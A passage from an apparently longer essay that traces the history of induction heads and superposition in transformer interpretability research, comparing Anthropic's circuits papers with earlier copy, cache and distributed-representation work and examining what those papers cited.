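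Other researchers were working on the same mechanism, and anyone building language models between 2016 and 2018 could easily have come across it. Grave and colleagues reported that Stephen Merity and co-authors had independently applied it in 2016, in a version that learns how to compare the present state with earlier ones. Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017), in *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, extended the cache to millions of saved states by using fast approximate searches for the nearest ones. *Fast Parametric Learning with Activation Memorization* (2018) listed half a dozen papers on language models with this kind of memory, and gave as one of its uses exploiting the tendency of rare words to recur close together.

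### What NLP researchers saw in trained heads

The transformer, introduced in 2017, has no separate copying component. Its attention heads learn during training which tokens to attend to, and by 2019 NLP researchers were cataloguing what the heads had learned. Much of this work was on BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark and co-authors found heads that matched specific grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. Voita and co-authors studied translation models the same year and found that a few specialised heads contributed most to the translations, so many of the others could be removed. Kovaleva and co-authors sorted BERT's attention maps into a handful of recurring patterns, including a diagonal one in which tokens attend to their neighbours.

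In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), Jesse Vig and Yonatan Belinkov, whose later complaint first raised this subject, examined GPT-2 small, which predicts the next token as today's chatbots do. They found that attention followed grammatical relations most closely in the middle layers and reached furthest back in the deepest ones. GPT-2 also contains induction heads, as the student Tom Lieberum later found. But Vig and Belinkov were studying grammar and distance, and ordinary sentences contain little of the repetition that induction heads respond to.

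Several of these studies identified one half of the mechanism, heads that attend to the token just before the current one. By 2022 the circuits researchers themselves treated it as widely accepted that such heads form in many models, citing Voita and Clark. A previous-token head seems unremarkable on its own, because its attention pattern shows where it gets information but not which later part of the model uses that information or what for.

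### How an induction head works

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic worked this out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), for which they trained attention-only transformers with at most two layers. This was a drastic simplification, because the omitted MLP layers, which process each token separately, hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

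Elhage and colleagues could write what remained as a sum, because each head adds its output to the current token's list of numbers, which they called the residual stream. They split each head into two parts that they could study separately. One part determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the other determines how attending to those tokens affects the prediction.

In a one-layer model, the weight a head gives to an earlier token depends on that token, the current token and their positions. A head can learn to make "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". But a single head that does both must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, and Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors. Ten of the 12 heads in their one-layer model mainly copied, raising the probability of tokens that had already appeared, in places where those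 tokens seemed plausible. The weight these heads gave to an earlier token could not depend on what had come before it, because that information was at another position.

A second layer removes this limit. Take the sequence A B C D A, where the model is about to predict the sixth token:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. Position 2 contains B, and now also a record that the token before it was A.
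2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the records that the first head left, so the key at position 2 stands for A, the key at position 3 for B, and so on.
3. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head puts most of its attention there.
4. The head reads the token at position 2 itself, B, and raises the score of B as the next token.

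If the next token is B, the same procedure then predicts C, so a model with induction heads can continue "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat on the mat". It doesn't need to have seen the phrase in training, because the procedure is the same for any A and B.

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the first head's output goes into the second head's keys. They looked for it in the weights, from which one can calculate how attending to any token changes the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, this gives a table of 2.5 billion numbers, far too many to read. In a copying head, tokens should mostly raise their own scores. They summarised this with the eigenvalues of the table M, the numbers λ for which some combination of tokens *v* satisfies M*v* = λ*v*. A positive λ means that the combination raises its own scores.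 A random table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in the induction heads they were overwhelmingly positive, both for the table that governs copying and for the one that governs matching.

The researchers had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, so the eigenvalue evidence carried some risk of circularity. But strong composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues. The researchers also acknowledged that a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy. A more direct test used random tokens repeated three times, where no knowledge of English could help, and the heads still attended to the right places. Gu and colleagues had used random strings in 2016 for much the same reason.

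Chris Olah later reported a software error in the diagram of how the heads connect. The corrected diagram still showed the link to the previous-token head, but with more composition than the team had thought. Two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens.

An outside group at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how complete the explanation was. Adam Scherlis reported that the group replaced the learned attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution survived. Attending exactly to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to exact matches, or to the first token, preserved about 65%, and allowing matches on two tokens in a row added another 10%. The textbook description therefore covers most of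 what these heads do in small models, but leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

### From small models to large ones

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the much bigger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. By "in-context learning" they meant that a model predicts tokens better the further it gets into a text, which is broader than the common meaning of picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token.

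"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) studied 34 models. Most were small, with one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without. Six were full-scale models with between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. The team identified induction heads by their behaviour because weights are hard to analyse in larger models. They showed each model 25 random tokens repeated four times and computed a prefix-matching score, the average share of a head's attention that goes to the token that followed the current token earlier in the sequence. A separate copying score, from −1 to 1, measured how much a head boosts the prediction of the token it attends to. The team defined an induction head as one that does both prefix matching and copying.

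The most striking result was that in-context learning appeared abruptly during training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was less than 0.15 before this window and about 0.4 after it. At a difference of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, had no such change.

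The changes in the models' predictions also fit this explanation. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, one model became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name came up again, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that happen together may still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested one themselves: the models might at this point learn to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. They therefore changed the architecture so that each key could blend in the key from the position before:

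kⱼ ← σ kⱼ + (1 − σ) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own σ, between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer can do what normally takes two heads. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. This is better evidence than the timing alone, but it shows only that making induction easier is enough to cause the improvement in small models. Larger models could also rely on other mechanisms.

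The team's best evidence came from ablation, which meant setting one head's output to zero and measuring the effect. They ran more than 50,000 ablations, keeping later heads' attention patterns as they were in the intact model. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but the team considered this only suggestive evidence that they were the main cause, because MLP layers can combine the outputs of several heads in complicated ways.

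"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) did not include ablations of the full-scale models, where the compute required rises faster than model size. It also used only 14 or 15 training snapshots of each full-scale model, compared with 200 of each small one, so a coincidence in timing is weaker evidence. The paper rated the evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones. Its abstract calls the evidence for the general hypothesis "preliminary and indirect".

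For large models, Olsson and colleagues offered examples of individual heads. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-token test also attended to the right words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Olsson and colleagues inferred from such cases that heads which copy exact strings can also complete patterns by rough similarity. That seems plausible, but they chose these heads for their interesting behaviour, and the translation head had a copying score of only 0.20. We can't infer from a few good examples what share of in-context learning such heads provide.

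### The rule and the discovery

The rule that induction heads follow was in print by 2016. The table compares the two closest precedents with the simplest induction head.

| | Continuous cache | CopyNet's selective read | Induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is matched | The present hidden state and all saved states | The word just written and the words of the source | The current token and the token before each earlier position |
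| Who supplies the matching | The designers | The designers | Training |
| Step to the following word | Built in, because the cache saves each state with the next word | Learned, according to Gu and colleagues' hypothesis | Learned, by means of a previous-token head |
| Effect on the prediction | Makes words that followed similar states more likely | Helps the network choose the next word to copy | Makes the attended token more likely |

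The cache and the induction head match very closely. In the cache, each word xⱼ is labeled with the state hⱼ₋₁ from just before the word appeared. In an induction head, position *j* has a key made from token *j* − 1. Both attach to every word a description of what preceded it, compare those descriptions with the current context, and copy the word whose description fits best. The modified architecture that Olsson and colleagues tested is even closer to the cache. As σ goes to zero, each position uses the previous position's key, which is the same offset that Grave and colleagues had built into their cache.

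The cache compares summaries of all the text so far, so it can respond to a similar context even when the last word is different, whereas the simplest induction head matches a single token. The version that Olsson and colleagues proposed for large models is closer to the cache because it allows approximate matches between similar tokens. They called it a "nearest neighbor" form of pattern completion, and the 2017 version of the cache also used nearest-neighbour search to work at scale.

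CopyNet resembles a variant of the induction head that Olsson and colleagues thought they had seen in GPT-2. In that variant, one head finds the earlier copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and a later head adds one to that position and attends there. CopyNet's selective read similarly retrieves a state that contains the position of a matching word, and the network can then move that position one step to the right. Olsson and colleagues called their variant "pointer-arithmetic", apparently after the programming term and not after pointer networks.

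The 2021 finding was still new. Grave's team put the copying rule into their model by hand, so their results could show that the rule was useful but not that a network would discover it. CopyNet and Merity's model come closer because they have learned parts, but those parts operate within a copying mechanism that was designed. Vinyals and colleagues saw attention point to answers without being designed to, but they didn't trace how the network computed where to point. The circuits researchers showed that a plain transformer learns the rule when trained to predict the next token, that the rule requires two heads working together, and that both can be found in the weights. On the first two of the three questions for such cases, the earlier work had stated nearly the same rule but had not shown it arising in a comparable trained system.

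The circuits papers did not mention these precedents. None of the 51 references in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* is a paper on pointer networks, CopyNet, the pointer-generator or the continuous cache. It does cite NLP research, including Voita, Clark and three other works on attention heads. For general related work, it refers readers to the 2021 paper, which discusses studies of attention heads at some length and credits them with helping the project. Elhage and colleagues also wrote there that most of their mathematical observations about transformers were not new, but the running text of their related-work section names no copy or cache model.

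It is unclear whether the researchers knew of these models. Olsson and colleagues looked for forerunners of the translation head. They wrote that they knew of nothing "quite so general", but that some earlier attention patterns looked similar in retrospect, and they cited the 2014 translation paper whose attention mechanism Vinyals and colleagues had adapted. They seem to have searched descriptions of attention patterns rather than designs for copying. People who design copy models and people who reverse-engineer trained models describe their work in different terms, so the connection would be easy to miss, and nothing in either paper suggests that anyone hid it.

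Leaving out the cache also weakened the research, though probably only slightly. Grave and colleagues had already measured how much a pure match-and-copy rule improves a language model. Their cache lowered perplexity from 99.3 to 68.9, a reduction in loss of about 0.37, and reduced loss by about 0.18 on the larger dataset. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.4 that Olsson and colleagues reported, because they are averages over all tokens in a different kind of network. But attaching a cache to a one-layer transformer would have been an easy way to estimate how much of the 0.4 simple copying can account for. This baseline would have been most useful for the large models, where the team had no ablations.

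No critic, Saphra and Wiegreffe included, appears to have published the specific charge that induction heads repeat pointer or cache models.

### The mechanism since 2022

The basic mechanism has held up well. In a February 2023 summary added to the 2021 paper, Olah noted that several groups had reproduced the general results and that Chan and co-authors had used a method called causal scrubbing to describe induction heads more rigorously. Lieberum had already found heads that meet the behavioural definition in the publicly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. Anthropic is still studying attention heads, and in *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) released an interactive tool for examining what individual heads do in large models.

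Researchers have also revised the idea that induction works one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht and co-authors found what they call concept-level induction heads, which attend to the ends of words split into several tokens and copy each word's meaning as a unit. These heads work alongside the token-level ones and matter for tasks such as translating a word, while the token-level heads matter for copying nonsense exactly. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models tended to paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

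## Superposition in the circuits papers, 2017–2023

The circuits researchers came to superposition through image classifiers, several years before they studied language. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) generated pictures to show what individual neurons in a classifier respond to. They started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. Since one run gives only one extreme example, they also generated several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them. This produced several kinds of ball for one neuron, and cats, foxes and cars for another, unit 55 in a layer called mixed4e.

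Olah and his co-authors described such neurons as "strange mixtures of ideas" and did not explain them. They concluded that neurons might be the wrong units for understanding a network and considered directions instead, but the evidence was mixed. One earlier team had found random directions just as meaningful as single neurons, while another had found single neurons easier to interpret. To Olah's team, random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than neurons did, and they said they had almost no idea how to pick out the meaningful directions.

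The circuits group was one of several to observe mixed neurons, and its own contribution was an explanation for them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, mentions reports of them in vision models by Nguyen and co-authors in 2016 and by Mu and Andreas in 2020. It also mentions a 2020 study by Geva and co-authors, in which neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Plaut and McClelland had discussed "multiplex" neurons in the brain in 2010.

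*Zoom In* gave that explanation in March 2020. Olah and his new co-authors had been studying InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and had found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. They expected the next layer to have a car detector too, but the network spread the car feature over many neurons there, most of which mainly detected dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing could not simply be a failure to tell them apart. They called the mixing superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. A later layer can still recover the dog feature, they wrote, as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. They explained in a footnote that a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

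This was a hypothesis based on one circuit. Nobody had counted the features in InceptionV1, so nobody knew whether it had more features than neurons. The team also hoped to "unfold" polysemantic neurons into pure ones, and wrote that disentanglement researchers were studying essentially the same problem. But *Zoom In* cites no paper on disentanglement among its 44 references. It also doesn't cite Arora's paper on word senses or the connectionist work of the 1980s.

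### The toy model

Two and a half years later, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic and Harvard tested whether a network would learn to represent more features than it has dimensions. They avoided the problem of counting features by creating artificial ones. Each input to their network is a list *x* of *n* numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero, meaning absent, with probability *S*, which they called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

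The network has to squeeze the *n* numbers into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers and then restore them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix *W* has one column Wᵢ for each feature, and this column is the feature's direction in the smaller space. To restore a feature, the network takes the dot product of *h* with that feature's direction and adds a constant from the list *b*, the bias. ReLU is a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise the loss

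L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over all features and inputs. The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, so errors on important features cost more. After training, the researchers could read the result directly from *W*. A column with a length near 1 means that the network represents the feature, and a length near 0 means that it ignores it.

They also trained a version without ReLU. This linear network always represented the *m* most important features at right angles and ignored the rest, at every level of sparsity. Its loss behaves like

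Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum gets smaller as the network represents more features. The second is the cost of interference, and it grows whenever two directions are not at right angles. In a linear network the benefit of an extra feature never outweighs this cost. Elhage and colleagues adapted the formula from a paper on linear networks by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli. Its second author is the same James McClelland who co-wrote the 1986 chapter on distributed representations.

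ReLU changes the second sum. Suppose only feature *i* is present, with a value of 1. Its interference with each other feature *j* now costs

Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

If two feature directions are more than 90 degrees apart, their dot product is negative and ReLU sets it to zero, so the interference causes no error. A slightly negative bias can also cancel a small positive dot product. The network can therefore represent extra features with little error, as long as few of them are present at once.

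### Five features in two dimensions

The paper's simplest example has five features of different importance and two dimensions. When every input contained all five features, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two pairs, with the directions in each pair pointing opposite ways. At 90% it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

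Opposite pairs work because ReLU discards negative numbers. Suppose two features share one dimension, so that *h* = x₁ − x₂. If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is absent, *h* is 0.8 and the network restores (0.8, 0). If only the second is present, with a value of 0.5, *h* is −0.5 and the network restores (0, 0.5). But if both are present with those values, *h* is 0.3, the network returns (0.3, 0), and both features are wrong by 0.5.

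In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. A single feature with a value of 1 adds about 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two. ReLU removes the −0.81. To reduce the 0.31, the network learns a slightly negative bias, and it lengthens all five directions to compensate. The pentagon therefore has some interference even when only one feature is present, and every feature interferes with all the others. Its advantage is that it includes the fifth feature. At 80% sparsity, about 26% of inputs contain two or more of the five features. At 90%, only 8% do, so collisions are much less of a problem.

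Networks with 20 features in five dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, more regular shapes appeared. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature in an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1), or half a dimension. A feature in a triangle gets two thirds of a dimension, in a tetrahedron three quarters, and in a pentagon two fifths. The measured fractions clustered at these values instead of varying smoothly. The researchers found this almost too elegant to be true and thought there was a good chance that it was partly peculiar to their toy model.

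### The phase change

To find out when superposition begins, the team trained small networks with two features and only one dimension to represent them. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1, varied the importance of the other from 0.1 to 10, and varied the sparsity of both, training ten networks for each setting. The networks either left out the extra feature, used the whole dimension for it, or represented the two features in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp, so the researchers called them phase changes.

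Comparing the losses shows where such boundaries come from. Let *p* = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present, and *I* the importance of the extra feature. If the network does not encode the extra feature and always outputs its average value, the loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). If it leaves out the other feature instead, the loss is p/3 − p²/4. If it encodes the two in opposite directions along the same dimension, errors occur only when both are present, and the loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

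When features are rare, the loss from ignoring one shrinks roughly in proportion to *p*, the probability that it is present, while the loss from sharing shrinks in proportion to *p*². When each feature is present half the time, sharing is best only if the extra feature is between about 0.67 and 1.5 times as important as the other. When each is present a tenth of the time, this range widens to between 0.06 and 17.5. Above *p* = 4/7, sharing is never the best of the three arrangements. The lowest achievable loss changes continuously at each boundary, but the weights that achieve it jump from one arrangement to another.

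Training is less tidy than this comparison suggests. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, one of several outside researchers who reproduced the basic results, solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without a bias. He found another arrangement, in which both features point the same way and the network cannot distinguish them. This occurs when both features are common and important. He also found that in part of the diagram the weights change gradually from one arrangement to another. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that replacing ReLU with another function makes the diagram look quite different. The general dependence on sparsity and importance therefore seems well supported, but the exact boundaries depend on the network's design.

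All these networks only store and restore features. The team also trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When each feature was present at least 30% of the time, every neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons became slightly mixed, and at 0.1%, all of them were highly mixed. This is the closest the paper came to reproducing polysemantic neurons like those in InceptionV1. The experiment also showed that a network can do at least some computation on features in superposition.

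### The compressed-sensing bound

The number of features that can fit is a question for compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from fewer measurements. In general this is impossible, because many different lists give the same measurements. It often becomes possible if one knows that most of the entries are zero. In several versions of the problem, recovering a list of *n* entries with at most *k* non-zero ones requires

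m = Ω(k log(n/k))

measurements, where Ω means "at least this many, up to a constant factor". If *k* stays fixed, *n* can grow exponentially with *m*, so a modest number of dimensions could hold a vast number of features.

In the toy model, however, the share of features present stays fixed, not their number. A network with twice as many features has twice as many present at once, so *k* is about (1 − S)n. Substituting this gives

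m = Ω(−n(1 − S) log(1 − S))

and the number of features can now grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The sparsity determines how many fit per dimension. If one takes the unknown constant to be 1 and uses natural logarithms, 1,000 features need about 230 dimensions when each is present 10% of the time, 46 when each is present 1% of the time and seven at 0.1%.

Elhage and colleagues proved the connection in an appendix by showing how to turn a sufficiently accurate toy model into a compressed-sensing algorithm, then applying a lower bound that Do Ba, Indyk, Price and Woodruff had published in 2010. The proof assumes that the network restores every sparse input with very little error, and that *W* roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. Trained toy models often violate the first assumption because they ignore unimportant features. The bound also limits only what is possible,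 and training may not come close to it.

"Toy Models of Superposition" gives the mathematicians ample credit for this. It cites about a dozen works on compressed sensing and sparse recovery, compares the toy model with them point by point, and thanks Piotr Indyk, a co-author of the 2010 theorem, for discussing the results.

### What the paper said about its ancestry

The introduction to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) states that "feature superposition isn't a novel idea". Elhage and colleagues related it to compressed sensing and to distributed codes in neuroscience and deep learning. They also wrote that earlier interpretability papers had speculated about it, citing *Zoom In* and *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). Both came from Chris Olah's own group, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In their related work section, they traced superposition in neural networks to two separate origins,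 their own hypothesis and a 2019 paper by Cheung and co-authors, who had stored several complete models in a single set of weights.

The first version's 57 references include nothing by Arora, Smolensky or Hinton. Between them, these three had described representing more vectors than a space has dimensions, calculated the resulting interference and reported evidence from trained word vectors. The paper cites Tony Plate only in a footnote about the binding problem, which the team said their work did not address. Plate's work in the 1990s on storing sums of nearly perpendicular vectors was much closer to the team's subject than the binding problem was.

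The omission of Arora is harder to understand than that of the connectionists. Smolensky wrote about symbolic structures, using a different vocabulary and vectors he chose himself. Arora's team used the word "superposition" in a paper about word embeddings, a subject *Toy Models of Superposition* discusses repeatedly. *Toy Models* cites the finding that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen", and remarks that superposition can also occur in a word embedding. Arora's team had published evidence of this in 2016.

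The team claimed less novelty than the gaps in its reference list might suggest. They wrote that they knew of no work that had "unambiguously demonstrated" feature superposition in neural networks. Arora's results don't clearly contradict this, because his team inferred the atoms of discourse from word vectors and had no independent list of the true atoms to check them against. But the first version didn't cite Arora's work, so its readers would not have known to compare the two.

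"Toy Models of Superposition" discussed disentanglement more fully than the circuits work had in 2020. Disentanglement aims to learn representations that separate the factors behind the data, a goal the paper credits to Yoshua Bengio and co-authors. Researchers typically train a network that generates pictures and try to make each internal variable control one thing, such as the rotation of an object or the lighting. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might be a major reason why this is difficult. Work on disentanglement often assumes that a few important variables explain the data, whereas a network may need a huge number of rare ones that matter only collectively. Within months, a critic argued that superposition is just entanglement under a new name. Whether or not that is right, the paper had already cited the disentanglement literature and explained how it thought the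 two ideas were related.

### The amended version

The team later revised the paper on its website without changing the original date, 14 September 2022. In the revised version, Elhage and colleagues write that Arora's work is the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial neural networks. They describe its atoms of discourse and add that Gabriel Goh extended the idea to other kinds of embeddings.

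Goh was a co-author of *Zoom In*, and the first version of *Toy Models of Superposition* thanks him for detailed feedback. So at least one person close to both papers had worked with Arora's idea, although neither paper cited it at first. This doesn't show that Elhage or Olah knew of it. Goh may not have connected the structure of embeddings with the behaviour of neurons, since the revised text presents these as parallel lines of research. But Goh's involvement makes distance between two communities seem a less likely explanation for the omission.

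The revision also changed how the team described its own contribution. The team now wrote that earlier work had shown that assuming something like superposition can help to find interpretable structure, while their own work had shown a case in which superposition is the "ground truth" of a model and not only a useful interpretation afterwards. This fairly describes the difference between the toy models and Arora's word vectors, a comparison the team could make only after citing him.

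A new section covers sparse coding, the method Arora's team had used to find the atoms. The first version had proposed sparse coding for finding features in superposition, but did not mention that anyone had tried it on learned representations. The new section says that earlier researchers had done so. It also reports that Sharkey and co-authors, following up on the original paper, had recovered the known features of a toy dataset with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that does sparse coding.

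The amended *Toy Models of Superposition* mentions vector symbolic architectures in a list of further connections that readers had pointed out. These models, which include Plate's holographic representations, compute with sums of nearly perpendicular vectors. Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021) had called "computing in superposition" their distinguishing feature more than a year before Anthropic's team wrote about performing computation in superposition. The phrases are nearly identical, but the work is less similar, because a designer chooses the vectors and operations in a vector symbolic architecture, whereas the absolute-value network learned its own.

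The groups had some contact. Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist who co-wrote the review by Kleyko and colleagues, also co-wrote the 2019 paper on storing several models, and *Zoom In* thanks him for comments. This contact makes it less surprising that somebody eventually pointed out the connection, but it is weak evidence that the authors had known about it all along.

The same list includes frames, a generalisation of coordinate systems that allows more vectors than dimensions. One well-known example, the Mercedes-Benz frame, has three vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, forming the triangle that the toy model learned. *Toy Models of Superposition* says its authors did not understand this further work well enough to review it in detail.

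They also thanked Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing out useful earlier research that the first version had left out by oversight. This is the most direct evidence of what the team knew, and it suggests that they overlooked the work and corrected the record when told about it. The correction was incomplete because it still dated the idea to the 2010s, although Smolensky had written in 1990 about fitting an unlimited number of role vectors into a finite network. Arora's reference is the earliest only if one excludes networks with designed representations.

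### Four shapes in four colours

People often asked the Anthropic researchers how superposition differed from distributed representations. Olah (2023) answered that May in an informal note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, using an example that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe had published in 1989. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already borrowed the example for a shorter version of the same argument. In Thorpe's example, a group of on-off neurons has to represent any of 16 combinations of four shapes and four colours, and he described four codes for doing so.

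| Thorpe's name for the code | How it represents a green square | Olah's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One neuron, out of 16, that responds only to green squares | No superposition |
| Semi-local | One of four colour neurons and one of four shape neurons | Composition |
| Semi-distributed | One combination of neurons for green and another for square, where each neuron also serves other colours or shapes | Composition and superposition |
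| High-distributed | A pattern over four neurons, like a four-digit binary number | Maximal superposition |

Olah argued that representations vary in two separate ways, composition and superposition, rather than along the single scale that the names "local" and "distributed" suggest. In composition, the network represents an object by its independent properties, so it represents green the same way in a green square as in a green circle. In superposition, the network represents more things than it has neurons by letting them share neurons.

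The codes differ in which objects a later neuron can pick out. Suppose this neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights and responds when the total passes a threshold. With the local code, it can respond to any selection of objects, for example to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. With the semi-local code it can't, because the two wanted objects together use the same four weights (black, white, circle and triangle) as the two unwanted ones. Their combined totals are therefore equal, so the wanted objects can't both be above the threshold while the unwanted ones are both below it. But the semi-local code makes it easy to pick out everything green. With the high-distributed code, a later neuron cannot pick out most colours or shapes.

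Olah also argued that composition and superposition compete for the same space. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 possible patterns. If features can occur in any combination, ten features use up all of these patterns. If only one feature is ever present at a time, the neurons can represent 1,024 features. If at most two are ever present together, there are enough patterns for 44 features, though this count ignores how hard it would be to read them out. Sparse features leave room for superposition because most combinations never occur.

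He did not claim to have discovered any of this. He wrote that the group lacked a comprehensive knowledge of neural coding and connectionism, that researchers in those fields had very possibly observed it already, and that he would be "very indebted" to anyone who sent references.

The 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart already contained the main ideas behind Olah's trade-off, since it explained that a few units can represent many items one at a time but not many at once. However, it presented generalisation and the efficient use of units as two advantages of the same kind of representation. Olah attributed generalisation to composition and efficiency to superposition, and pointed out that a network gets more of one by giving up some of the other. This is a useful clarification, even if someone had made it before.

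### What the toy models added

Before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, others had published the claim that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They had also explained that this works best when few features are present at once, and Smolensky had calculated how the interference builds up. The geometry of nearly perpendicular directions and the limits on recovering sparse vectors came from mathematics, as the paper said.

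Elhage and colleagues trained a network on features known in advance and watched it begin to use superposition as those features became rarer. They could see each feature's direction in the weights, and they found that ordinary training produced superposition without anyone designing it. Nobody in the earlier work covered here had run such an experiment. Smolensky and Plate designed their vectors, the network that Hinton and colleagues trained had plenty of units, and Arora and colleagues had to infer what was in the vectors they studied.

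Their account of when this happens was also new in an important way. Smolensky's formula gives the amount of interference for a given set of vectors, but it doesn't predict which items a network will represent if it can't represent them all equally well. In the toy model, the answer depends on how important and how rare each feature is, and one can calculate it for small cases. The account also explains why the same layer can contain both clean and polysemantic neurons.

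The demonstration is limited because its setup strongly favored a shared code. The researchers built the data out of sparse, independent features and rewarded the network for restoring as many of them as possible. The result shows that training can find such a code, but not that a language model has features of this sort. The team acknowledged that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their main evidence about real networks was that the toy models reproduced known patterns, such as the larger share of polysemantic neurons in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are presumably rarer.

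Somewhat more direct evidence came in 2023. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Gurnee and co-authors found that many neurons in a family of language models were polysemantic, and that combinations of a few such neurons could cleanly identify a concept. One would expect this if features are directions shared among neurons. Interference has also remained a practical problem for the circuits group. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) called the connections that interference creates a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole, beyond its behaviour on particular examples.

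### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues claimed one difference from neuroscience, which was that they treated the chance of features occurring together as a central concept. They had not seen this in "the neuroscience literature we have encountered". The qualification was wise, because psychologists had been discussing the superposition catastrophe, the ambiguity of overlapping patterns, since the 1980s. Bowers and colleagues centred their 2014 experiments on it, but Elhage and colleagues do not cite them. They do mention "grandmother neurons", hypothetical brain cells that each respond to a single person or object, which are part of the debate to which Bowers was contributing.

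The two teams found similar effects. Bowers's networks developed more selective units when they had to hold more words at once. In the absolute-value experiment, neurons represented single features when many features were present at once, and mixtures of features when features were rare.

Elhage's team also tested the effect of features occurring together, separately from how common the features were. They trained a network with ten dimensions on two groups of ten features, where the features in each group always appeared together. The network placed the features within each group almost at right angles to one another, so all the serious overlap was between groups. When features never appeared together, the network tended to represent them in opposite directions.

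This evidence concerns directions, while Bowers measured single units. A set of perpendicular directions can still involve every neuron, so keeping features apart does not by itself make neurons selective. The absolute-value network is the better comparison because it applies ReLU to each neuron separately, which favors aligning features with individual neurons. Bowers's 2015 network also had units to spare, whereas the toy models never had enough room for all their features.

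The 2015 study also suggested that a network develops selective units only if it also has to cope with new combinations. The toy models could not reveal this condition because they always met it, since the researchers drew every input at random and never ran out of new ones. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) noted that the original toy-model study had covered only unlimited data, and turned to networks that overfit, learning their training examples too closely. Anyone who had read Bowers's paper in 2022 would have had a reason to vary the amount of data from the start.

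## Charges from within the safety community, February 2023

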